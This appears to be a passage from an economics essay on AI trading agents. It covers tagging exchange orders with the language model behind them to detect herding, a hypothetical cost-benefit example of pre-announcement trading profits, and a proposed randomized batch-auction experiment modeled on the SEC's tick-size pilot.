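Ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders, while blockchain records show many failures but often don't identify who owns the bots. European exchanges already record a code for the algorithm behind an order, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms that use the same language model would appear unrelated. Adding the model's name and version to the order records would be an inexpensive way to look for the herding that worries the Bank of England.

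Suppose such data show that the agents in one market earned $40 million in a year, $30 million of it on the day before scheduled company announcements. Their owners spent $18 million on predicting those announcements, including $4 million that was pure profit for data suppliers. Hardly any company changes its plans overnight, so society probably lost about $14 million on this research, excluding the suppliers' profit, plus the value of any trades that adverse selection deterred. The other $10 million is harder to interpret. The benefit could be many times that amount if companies learned about bad projects months in advance from the research behind it, or it could be nothing.

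Trading data can't show whether the agents' trading has social value, because they don't include the decisions people make after looking at a price. A regulator could learn more from an experiment, for example by holding batch auctions for the shares of a random half of smaller companies and comparing how the two halves invest. The Securities and Exchange Commission ran a similar trial from 2016 to 2018, when it widened the minimum price step for about 1,200 smaller companies' shares and left others unchanged as a control group. An experiment on investment would probably have to last longer, since a new factory can take years to plan. The agents would keep changing during that time.
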